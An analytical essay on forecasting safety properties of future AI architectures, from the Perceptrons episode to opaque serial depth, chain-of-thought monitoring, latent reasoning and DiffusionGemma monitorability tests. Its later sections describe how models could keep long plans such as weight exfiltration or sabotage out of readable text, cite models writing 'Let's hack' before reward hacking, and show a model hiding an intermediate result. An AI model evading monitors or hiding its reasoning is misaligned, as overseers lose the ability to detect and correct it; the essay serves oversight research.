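# Predicting the safety-relevant properties of future AI architectures

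## The problem of predicting a system that does not exist

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers often make claims about systems that nobody has built. Some expect future systems to seek power, or to reason in ways that people cannot follow. Others propose a design and expect it to be interpretable or safe. These claims all concern a safety-relevant property, which is a feature that changes how likely a system is to cause harm or how well people can detect and correct that harm. Many also concern an architecture, the fixed plan of a network's computation. If such a claim is right, it helps to know early, because a developer can change a design more easily than a finished product. But nobody can test a system before it exists, so researchers have to support the claim with argument.

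### What *Perceptrons* proved and what it guessed

Research on neural networks has a well-documented case of such a prediction. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights, and it learns when a training procedure changes those weights. In the 1960s the best-known kind was the perceptron, the work of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out to establish what such a machine could and could not compute. Their perceptron examines a black-and-white figure X through a fixed set of simple tests. Each test φ returns 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each result by a weight α, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

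ψ(X) = 1 if and only if Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

Learning can change the weights and the threshold. It cannot change the tests.

One of their theorems shows that if each test covers only a small patch of the picture, no choice of weights can correctly classify every figure as being in one piece or not. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. Figures 10 and 01 are in one piece, while 00 and 11 are not. Let s be the weighted total for 00 minus the threshold. A correct machine must have s ≤ 0. Changing the left end turns 00 into 10 and adds some amount a, so s + a > 0. Changing the right end turns 00 into 01 and adds b, so s + b > 0. Since s ≤ 0, b must be positive. No test covers both ends, so changing both adds exactly a + b. For 11, the total minus the threshold is therefore s + a + b, which is also above zero, and the machine wrongly classifies 11 as being in one piece.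 Because the proof applies to any choice of weights, neither more training nor a better learning rule would have helped.

That result still holds, but a remark near the end of the book turned out to be wrong. It concerned networks with further layers of units between input and output, known as hidden units. Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units add power, and had pointed out that with enough of them and the right connections, a network can perform any mapping from inputs to outputs. But they had no procedure for finding the right connections. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) quotes the remark in full. In it, Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers. They were careful to present this as an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that finding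 out whether it was right would be valuable research. The remark also appears apart from the theorems, in a closing chapter that Yuxi Liu, in *reading perceptron book*, describes as mostly interpretations and brief lessons.

Rumelhart and his co-authors took up the invitation with a procedure now known as backpropagation. It runs an input through the network, compares the output with the target, and passes the error backwards through the same connections, so that every hidden unit receives its own error signal δ. Each weight changes in proportion to δ at the receiving end times the activity at the sending end. They tried this on the exclusive-or problem, in which the network must turn its output on when exactly one of two inputs is on. This requires hidden units, though one is enough. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would discover a powerful convergence theorem. Rumelhart and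 his colleagues did not guarantee that their method would always work, but in their experiments it reached a solution in virtually every case they tried.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, complained that readers had taken the book as proof that neural networks had no future, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He conceded that the book had misled them by suggesting that one-layer machines were the central issue. He then repeated the forecast, warning that networks of this kind scale very badly. The new results all came from toy problems, the exclusive-or network had needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn four cases, and nobody had a theory to show that performance would survive at realistic size. He was right that the theory was missing, but the forecast was wrong. Many-layered networks with billions of weights, trained by backpropagation, now underlie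 the leading language models.

Minsky and Papert, who knew perceptrons as well as anyone alive, were therefore right about the class of machines they had analysed but wrong twice about similar machines. Papert's recollections give a reason to expect this. He recalled that even for the simplest perceptrons, he and Minsky sometimes took years to prove one of their intuitions or discover that it was seriously flawed.

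### Architecture, weights and training

An architecture specifies which operations a network applies, in what order, and where information can flow. It does not include the weights, which training adjusts over many examples to improve the network's outputs on some measure, so two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight.

Most language models use the Transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A Transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector using the vectors at earlier positions, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next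 token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the next forward pass on the longer text.

The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass contains a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. People can read that text, so safety researchers care how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next. Some of them measure this as opaque serial depth.

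A recurrent network carries an internal vector from one step to the next, so it can run a long calculation without producing any text in between. Some newer designs bring this ability to the Transformer. A looped Transformer, for example, applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token.

Recurrent and layered networks differ less than they seem to. *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), the published version of the backpropagation paper, shows how to turn any recurrent network into an ordinary layered one that behaves identically over a finite period. The method makes one copy of the network for each time step, feeds each copy into the next, and keeps the weights the same in every copy. A block of ten layers that runs four times is therefore a forty-layer network whose weights repeat. Knowing that a network is recurrent thus tells us little about its safety by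 itself. The number of steps that can run in a row matters more, as does whether anything readable passes between them.

### Why prediction is hard

The obvious obstacle is that there is no system to examine. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AI safety engineering relied mostly on testing and on formal methods, the mathematical checking of a program against a specification, and that both apply only to systems that already exist. Building a small prototype helps only partly, because results can improve or worsen with scale. Minsky and Papert reported that the perceptrons of their day usually worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones. The multilayer networks that Papert dismissed as toys later did far more at large scale than at small scale.

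With no sample, a forecaster must compare the new system with a reference class, which is the set of known cases it resembles. People disagree about which class to use. They may compare a future AI agent with today's language models, an ideally rational decision-maker, a human being or a company, and each comparison suggests different dangers. Even a modest design change can raise this problem. Because of the 1986 construction, one researcher can group a looped Transformer with deep layered networks and another can group it with recurrent networks without either being wrong.

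Behaviour also depends on training, which a description of the architecture does not specify. Rumelhart and his colleagues saw this in an experiment with very small networks. They trained a ring of three or five units to take a pattern and, two time steps later, show it shifted two places to the left. When they required every unit to stay off unless something turned it on, the network always learned the natural solution, moving the pattern one place per step. Without that requirement, other solutions appeared, and some networks passed through the reverse of the pattern, with on units switched off and off units switched on. These networks matched the natural solution after even numbers of steps but not odd ones. Training checked the result only after two steps, so the solutions scored equally well.

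Chance also affects what a network learns. In another experiment from *Learning Internal Representations*, a recurrent network learned to complete sequences of symbols from twenty examples and was then tested on five new ones. It completed four correctly. In a second run, with the same architecture and examples but different random starting weights, it completed all five. If runs can differ like this in networks with a few dozen units, anyone who claims that "systems with this architecture will do X" needs to give some account of how those systems will be trained, or argue that X follows however the training goes.

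The theorem about connected figures is one argument of the latter kind. An architecture also biases what a network will learn, even where it rules nothing out. Minsky, in *Logical vs. Analogical*, remarked that a seemingly neutral architecture still embodies an assumption about which things count as similar. A network without hidden units, for example, tends to give similar outputs for inputs that overlap. But such a bias only supports a claim about what is likely, and someone still has to show how strong the bias is.

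### Conditional claims and adoption forecasts

Many disputes about future architectures mix two kinds of claim. A conditional claim is that an architecture of a given kind will have a given property if developers build it. An adoption forecast is that developers will build and use that kind of architecture, usually by some date.

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal vectors and never writes down. Consider a conditional claim that if models reason this way, people who monitor them will miss plans that a chain of thought would have revealed, and a forecast that most leading models will reason this way within five years. Either can be true without the other. Only the conditional claim is true if latent reasoning does defeat monitoring but developers stay with text because latent reasoning is too expensive to train. If developers do switch, and researchers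 meanwhile learn to decode the vectors about as well as they read text, then the forecast is true but the conditional claim is false.

Anyone who wants to know how worried to be needs both parts:

P(adopted and hard to monitor) = P(adopted) × P(hard to monitor, given adopted)

If each factor is one half, the product is one quarter. The second factor is easy to misjudge because it refers to the versions that developers would choose to release, which may differ from the version a critic had in mind. If developers reject every latent-reasoning model that they cannot monitor, the released models will be easier to monitor than the average design. If they select only for speed, the released models could be harder to monitor than average. Evidence that a particular latent-reasoning model is opaque therefore bears on the second factor only to the extent that the model resembles those that would be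 adopted.

*Perceptrons* fits the same scheme. Its theorem about connected figures is a true conditional claim about machines whose tests each cover only a small patch of the image. Readers could learn little from it about the future of neural networks, because researchers went on to build other machines.

Claims about future systems rest on several kinds of argument, and six of them cover most of the debate:

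- An argument from the computation a design permits starts from where information can flow and concludes, for example, that a model able to reason at length in its internal vectors could hide that reasoning from readers.
- Arguments from developers' incentives hold that companies will adopt whatever improves performance for the money, including designs that are harder to oversee.
- An argument from optimal behaviour asks what a perfectly capable agent would do, and concludes that for most goals it would gather resources and avoid being switched off.
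- If the premise is what training selects for, the reasoning is that many different internal goals can produce the behaviour that training rewards, so a trained system may end up with a goal that nobody intended.
- Some researchers argue from the designer's intention: they leave out a dangerous ingredient, such as the ability to act in the world, and expect the finished system to be safe because of the omission.
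- The last kind extrapolates from findings on today's networks, on the ground that different networks trained on similar data often learn similar internal features.

### Methods for reasoning ahead

Muehlhauser and Hibbard propose to predict the properties of broad classes of future agents without a sample to study, using the mathematical form of the agents' design. They call this exploratory engineering, a term from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and cite precedents from other fields. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued from known physical law that it should be possible to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do some years before anyone knew how to build them.

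In AI, the method begins with a complete mathematical definition of an agent. Muehlhauser and Hibbard use finite versions of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable way the world might be, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The theorist then proves what any agent that fits the definition would do and looks for hazards. Some of these agents, for example, would seize control of their own reward signal. The theorist then changes the definition to see whether the hazard goes away.

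The precedents support the method less than they seem to. Feynman claimed that something was possible, and one success is enough to prove such a claim, whereas a claim that future agents will behave dangerously has to hold for the agents that developers actually build. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that some experts doubt that approximations of AIXI lead towards human-level AI, and that their models may never yield useful designs. They fall back on the more modest claim that idealised agents might reveal problems, whatever AI eventually looks like. Their example is the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, which computer security researchers later worked on. This more modest claim seems right, and it requires much less of the method than prediction does.

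Theorists also face a trade-off that Minsky and Papert had already met. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote of parallel computation. The narrower the class of machines, the more a theorist can prove about it, but the less likely a future system is to belong to it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard chose their class well in one respect. They picked AIXI-like agents partly because such agents must learn their own model of the world, whereas AI systems of the time, by their account, started from predefined ones. Today's language models likewise learn nearly everything they encode about the world from data.

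In his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano argued that developers might reach human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, by scaling up neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). If advanced AI might resemble current systems, he wrote, then researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, already have something to study. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody knows what powerful AI will look like. If the familiar methods are enough, the work may also be urgent, since there may be no conceptual breakthrough to wait for.

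This view has held up well in the decade since, as developers produced large language models mainly by scaling and refining methods known by 2017. But the prosaic view is a forecast, held with moderate confidence, that developers will keep using roughly the current methods. It leaves open whether a much larger system of the same kind will behave like the small one.

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argues that machine-learning systems have changed in kind, not only in degree, as they have grown, and that we should expect them to do so again. The pattern is common in physics, biology and economics. For example, uranium sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Steinhardt expects future systems to have some important failures that no existing system has, and he thinks these might appear too quickly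 for anyone to wait to see them before acting.

Steinhardt says most discussions of failure use either existing AI systems or human beings as an anchor, meaning a familiar case to reason from. He adds thought experiments as a third anchor, such as asking what an ideal optimiser would do. Each has weaknesses, and he would use them together, much as successful forecasters average over several reference classes. He has put rough weights on a longer list. Current machine learning gets a weight of 4, while complex systems get 3 and thought experiments get 2. The other anchors count for much less: he gives 0.5 to evolution, 0.4 to the economy, 0.3 to humans, 0.2 each to corporations and biological systems, and 0.1 to non-human animals. Humans receive less than 3 per cent of the total because he thinks a broad class of cases deserves more weight than any single example.

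Steinhardt gives current systems twice the weight of thought experiments, but he does not defend the exact figures and would accept the reverse. He rejects ratios of five to one or more in either direction, which he believes many people hold without saying so. Unlike the more philosophical writers on AI risk, he thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. He also takes reasoned speculation more seriously than most experimenters do. If he cannot strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of his three main anchors after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30 per cent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

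Steinhardt's weights fit the events of 1969 poorly. Evidence from existing systems supported Minsky and Papert, who could point to hundreds of perceptron projects with generally disappointing results. The human brain was evidence against them, because it is a many-layered network that learns. They considered the objection that people are universal learners, and answered that brains and cultures come with far more structure than a perceptron. In this case humans, an anchor Steinhardt weights at 0.3, would have been a better guide than current systems, which he weights at 4. A single episode cannot fix the weights, but it suggests that they should vary with the question. One reader objected to Steinhardt on this ground, saying that future systems will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others, so a general weight means little. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disputes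 are better, but kept the list as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements.

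## The argument that latent reasoning would be harder to monitor

Many AI safety researchers expect that a model that reasons in its internal vectors would be harder to monitor than one that reasons in writing. Their argument has the same form as Minsky and Papert's theorem about connected figures: it is about what a network cannot compute, whatever its weights, so it requires no assumption about a future model's goals. Most of the disagreement is about the argument's other assumptions, which concern which tasks are dangerous and what people can read.

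### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The usual reference for this argument is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It argues that developers should preserve a safety method in which an automated monitor reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that a developer can block the model's action or examine it more closely. The method has already caught misbehaviour, because models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

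The structure of a Transformer helps explain why a model would write down something so incriminating. Its computation forms a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Information moves right through attention and up from layer to layer, but never down. So a result from the top row can reach the bottom row only if the model turns it into a token, which enters at the bottom of the next column.

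Suppose a model has 60 layers and faces a problem that takes 600 layer-sized steps, each depending on the result of the one before, with no shortcut. Adding token positions doesn't help, because a single pass still allows only 60 sequential steps. The model needs at least ten passes, so it has to write intermediate results as text at least nine times.

Two further premises turn this into a safety argument. The first is that the most severe harms probably require long planning. Korbak and his co-authors have in mind a model that secretly copies its own weights out of the company, or one that sabotages research. The second is that people can read what the model writes, because training on human text gives it a strong tendency to use words as people do. If both hold, a model planning something difficult and harmful will have to write part of its reasoning in words that a monitor can understand.

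Korbak and colleagues do not claim this guarantees successful monitoring. The model has to write some of its reasoning, but the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the vectors. They also leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, where a single bad decision might be enough to cause them.

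They distinguish two reasons why a model might think in writing. On hard tasks it has to, because the grid allows no other way to do the work. On easier tasks it could do the work internally but often writes anyway, a tendency it acquired in training. More training can change that tendency, but the need to write on hard tasks lasts as long as the architecture does. They could not tell how much monitoring's success so far depends on each reason.

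Latent reasoning removes the limit. In COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta, the model feeds its final vector directly back into its first layer, bypassing the text. A 60-layer model that does this ten times can finish the 600-step problem without writing a word. The argument therefore shows that such a model could carry out a long plan unobserved, but not that it would.

### Measuring depth with circuits

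The number of layers is an awkward measure of how much a model can do between one token and the next. It is unclear, for example, whether a normalisation step (which rescales a vector) should count as a separate layer, or whether attention is deeper than a plain multiplication by weights. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind replace the layer count with a measure from computational complexity theory.

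Their measure uses circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, and connects them with wires. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by addition, multiplication or a similar operation, and the other applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f:

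Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

The number of gates in the circuits must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, almost any calculation would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could list the right output for every input.

Depth corresponds to the time a calculation takes with unlimited processors, so work that can run in parallel adds no depth. This makes depth a suitable measure for the argument, because a Transformer does an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a little in sequence. Using depth also connects the argument to results about what shallow circuits cannot do. For instance, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size can solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision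 process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty.

The paper works through a very small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The four units work in parallel, so the layer has depth 2.
- A unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), adds the four products in pairs (depth 2) and applies the function (depth 1), which makes 4.
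- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1) and adds them up (depth 2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a much wider layer is only slightly deeper.

*Opaque* serial depth is the longest stretch of computation in the circuit between one point that people can read, such as a token in a chain of thought, and the next. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so researchers build one circuit that performs the computation and measure its depth, which makes every published figure an upper bound.

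Brown-Cohen and his colleagues did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. In 22 of them attention looks back over only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has depth 169. The other four look back over the whole context of T tokens and have depth 151 + 2 log₂ T. Reading in the token, a final normalisation and the output step add 48. With the maximum context of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, and the bound is

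22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 30) + 48 = 4,490

The bounds for the larger models are 6,206 (4B), 8,754 (12B) and 11,662 (27B). The number of parameters grows about 27-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the depth grows only 2.6-fold.

The team also published a program that computes a bound on depth in seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than the hand calculations because it misses some simplifications. The team ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, a Transformer that sends each token through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. The model has 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the team concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth.

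This comparison is weak because the models also differed in layers and context length. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B had 48 layers and its maximum context of 128,000. The difference in layers alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Moreover, dividing a model into experts evidently does not guarantee a lower depth. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on the newer Gemma 4 models and got 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B but 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name suggests a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters.

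### How depth grows in different designs

How depth grows matters more than any single figure for predicting what a new architecture will allow. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of each vector, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The formulas from Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave out constant factors.

| Design | Longest unreadable path | Depth grows as |
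|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | One forward pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | All K passes in a row | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory that persists between conversations | Everything that went into making the stored memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
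| Text diffusion, if the tokens are readable after every step | One revision of the text | The depth of one forward pass |

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, log D is 13 and log T is 17, so the Transformer formula gives 60 × 30 = 1,800. With a thousand latent steps, it gives 1.8 million. The recurrent formula gives about 1.7 million, because an unreadable path can run through every token in the context. The formulas leave out constants, so only the rough ratios are meaningful, but the two larger figures are each about a thousand times the first. That gap is much larger than the one between a small Gemma model and a large one.

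A text diffusion model writes a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. If people can read the passage after each revision, the depth stays low because every revision starts from readable text. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues warn that low depth means less in this case. If a revision changes "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. A written chain of thought often includes the reason, because models have learned to imitate the way people explain themselves.

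### A version that works before training

Someone still has to decide which points are readable, and the March paper gives two ways of doing so without choosing between them. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point. The other is to ask what training shaped that point to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into rules. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published an earlier version in September 2026. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

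- Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, taught the model to produce something people can understand there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training. This excludes COCONUT's vectors, invented vocabularies, and "superpositions" that blend several candidate tokens into one vector.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Without this rule, a developer could translate a model's internal vectors into long passages of text, translate them back at the next step, and claim that the model reasons in English.
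- During training, no error signal passes backwards through the token from later computation. Such a signal could adjust the output in small ways that help the next step but correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

A developer can check all of this from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned way of running the model, and so can work out the depth before training starts. Directly testing how well monitors read a model is possible only once the model exists.

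For an ordinary Transformer with L layers, width d and context length S, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072, the logarithms are again 13 and 17:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the width adds only 4 to the depth of each layer, which raises the total from 5,160 to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers instead would double the total. If the same model takes 1,000 latent steps in a row, its depth is 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million.

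These figures can't be compared with those in the March paper because the two papers count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. A single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative sum with zero, which takes several gates under the DeepMind rules. Sheffield and colleagues' bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, against 4,490 in the March paper. The older bounds are still valid upper bounds under the new definition, but looser than necessary.

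The paper also applies the measure to other designs. A looped Transformer that repeats its whole stack k times has k times the depth. One variant also shares stored attention results between loops, so information from a late loop on one token can reach an early loop on the next, and the depth grows with the number of tokens. Some recurrent designs are shallower than the formula in the table suggests. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, normally carries a hidden vector from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation does the same work largely in parallel, so its depth is only moderately above that of a comparable Transformer.

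Ordinary growth in model size increases depth slowly. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Combining this with standard scaling rules and a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, Sheffield and his co-authors estimate that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, depth would take more than thirty years to grow a thousandfold, the same increase that a thousand latent steps would produce. Among open models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

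They also argue that a deep model would be likely to use its ability to reason without writing its steps down. Training routinely discourages visible signs of bad intent. Rewarding acceptable-looking answers can make the chain of thought look more acceptable too, and developers who find misbehaviour by reading chains of thought tend to keep adjusting the training until they no longer see it. Under this pressure, a shallow model would still have to write down parts of any long plan, but a deep one could learn to keep the plan in its vectors. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about training and has much less support than the argument about information flow.

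### A test on DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a real model, DiffusionGemma, to test the claim that latent computation is unreadable. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, is a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position, which is the average of the vectors for all the candidate tokens at that position, weighted by their probabilities. This vector can therefore carry several possibilities at once, even if none of them appears in the text.

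The depth depends almost entirely on how one classifies these vectors. If they are unreadable, 48 revisions form one long opaque path and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (In ordinary use the model stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure would be about a third as large.)

To find out which figure was more accurate, the team first removed most of the information in the vectors. At every revision and position, they kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3 per cent and replaced the rest with a uniform background. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, and keeping only the eight most probable tokens worked equally well. This means the model did not need the removed information for these tasks.

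The team then ran the model on 800 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations to see what the remaining tokens were. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at its position or one within ten positions of it. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of tokens were explained even at the earliest revisions. With the eight-token rule, many tokens at later revisions were unexplained. Most of these were probably noise, since the model was by then nearly certain of its first choice, but the team could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

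Engels and colleagues then gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 the same monitoring tests. In one kind, they changed something in the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the response that the change had affected the model's reasoning. In another, every correct solution had to use one of a known set of methods, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. The two models were about equally easy to monitor on both kinds. A third kind was meant to measure whether a monitor could spot misbehaviour, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only available dataset, so the comparison lacks the test closest to the safety question. The responses also ran over many canvases, which the model writes one after another in the ordinary way, so the tests could have missed hidden reasoning within a single canvas.

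Case studies showed that such reasoning can occur. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who read only the finished text would not see the 3, even though the calculation depended on it. A monitor that reads the intermediate canvases could see it, but its input would be much longer and it would cost more to run.

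DiffusionGemma shows that a model can pass vectors between its steps and still be largely readable. Engels and his co-authors warn against extending this finding to latent reasoning in general. DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of token vectors, which pushes them towards concepts that have names. A different design, or extensive training that rewards only correct answers, might remove that advantage.

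Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because pre-training does not tie its vectors to anything people can read. They accept that researchers can often decode those vectors, but expect this to work less well as models grow. The two classifications are compatible because they serve different purposes. Engels and colleagues examined a finished model and found it readable. Sheffield and colleagues use their rules to judge whether a design gives a reason to expect readability in advance, and DiffusionGemma's design gives only a weak reason.

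### What models do without writing

Depth limits what a model can do between tokens, but a model may not come close to that limit. A more direct test is to forbid the model to write any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can still solve. Redwood Research did this for mathematics and reported the results as 50 per cent time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. Without a chain of thought, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon had doubled every nine months over successive leading Anthropic models.

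Three and a half minutes of human mathematics doesn't involve much planning, which supports the view that models of that generation had to write out their reasoning to do long tasks. The trend is less reassuring, because if depth doubles every three to four years and the horizon every nine months, the horizon doubles four or five times while depth doubles once. The comparison is loose, since the two trends come from different sets of models and Anthropic does not publish the depth of its own, but it suggests that models are learning to do more with the depth they have.

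A detail of Redwood's method also supports this. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt substantially improved performance, and Redwood used the score with five repeats for models that benefited. Repeats add columns to the grid but no rows, so they hardly change the depth, yet they increase what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Tests like this come closer to measuring what matters for monitoring, but they are hard to standardise. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer immediately may not use its full ability, so the result could be too low. Researchers can fine-tune the model for the test, but this may teach it abilities it would not otherwise have. They also cannot run the test until the model exists, so they can judge a proposed design only by its depth.

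### Disagreements over what is readable

In the DiffusionGemma figures, a single judgement about the readability of one set of vectors changed the bound by a factor of about 26. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no clean formal definition settles such cases and that applying their measure will take a good deal of judgement.

The two groups also disagree about token superpositions, in which a model passes a blend of several candidate tokens to its next step instead of picking one. The DeepMind group would still count these states as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. They cite a study by Wu and colleagues, which found that only a few of the blended candidates matter in practice. Sheffield and his colleagues count the states as unreadable because the model never received blends as input in pre-training. If a model reasons this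 way for a thousand steps, counting the states as readable or unreadable changes the depth by a factor of a thousand.

A definition could avoid the question by calling a point readable whenever few enough bits pass through it. Sheffield and his co-authors considered this, but noted that a model reasoning in an invented vocabulary would count as shallow even if nobody could understand it, because it passes no more bits per step than one reasoning in English.

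Despite these disagreements, both papers count ordinary text as readable, and neither would count as readable a vector that training has shaped solely to help solve hard problems. Designs between these extremes are harder to classify, and developers may well prefer them. A claim that a future architecture "has high opaque depth" should therefore specify which states the speaker counts as unreadable, and why.

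### How low a bound has to be

The published figures are upper bounds on depth, so a low figure proves that the model cannot perform any calculation that needs more depth than that. But a high figure proves very little, since the model may have a shallower equivalent or may use its depth for something harmless.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, is an example. It runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 to the depth, adding 12,200 in all. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and his co-authors attribute the high figure to a flaw in their definition. They would allow an exception in such cases, and hope for a measure that gives less weight to long chains of trivial operations.

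The 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who also questions the value of the low bounds. Irving imagines a company that loops its model many times, lets it emit an occasional token, and declares it safe because there is only a low-depth circuit between tokens. He had put this kind of argument to specialists in circuit complexity, who had so far answered that a bound on depth gives little assurance unless it is *very* low. He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a depth of 100 by the finer count.

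*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) offers theoretical support for his view, although it does not discuss monitoring. It studies two problems that no Transformer of fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, assuming standard conjectures. One is keeping track of a changing state through a sequence. The other is deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, which resembles following a long logical argument. A Transformer of fixed depth can still solve these problems for inputs up to some size. For example, it can solve the connection problem for 128 points with 32 layers and for 2.1 billion points with 80 layers.

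The limit rises so fast because a network can join chains in pairs. It combines links into chains of two, then four, then eight, and 31 doublings reach 2.1 billion. By these figures, every two extra layers double the size of problem the network can solve. The earlier example of the 600-step problem therefore depends on its condition that there was no shortcut. Many problems that take a person hundreds of successive steps do have a shortcut, and a model might solve one of them in a single pass.

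Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In their experiments on the state-tracking problem, the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the theory. It is unknown whether the same holds for planning a cyberattack. Complexity theorists believe that some problems have no shortcut, but nobody has shown that the dangerous problems are among them.

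Irving is probably right that a bound such as 5,160 cannot certify a model as safe. His objection is weaker against using such bounds to compare designs, because a model with a depth of 5 million can do at least as much hidden reasoning as one with a depth of 5,000, and may be able to do far more.
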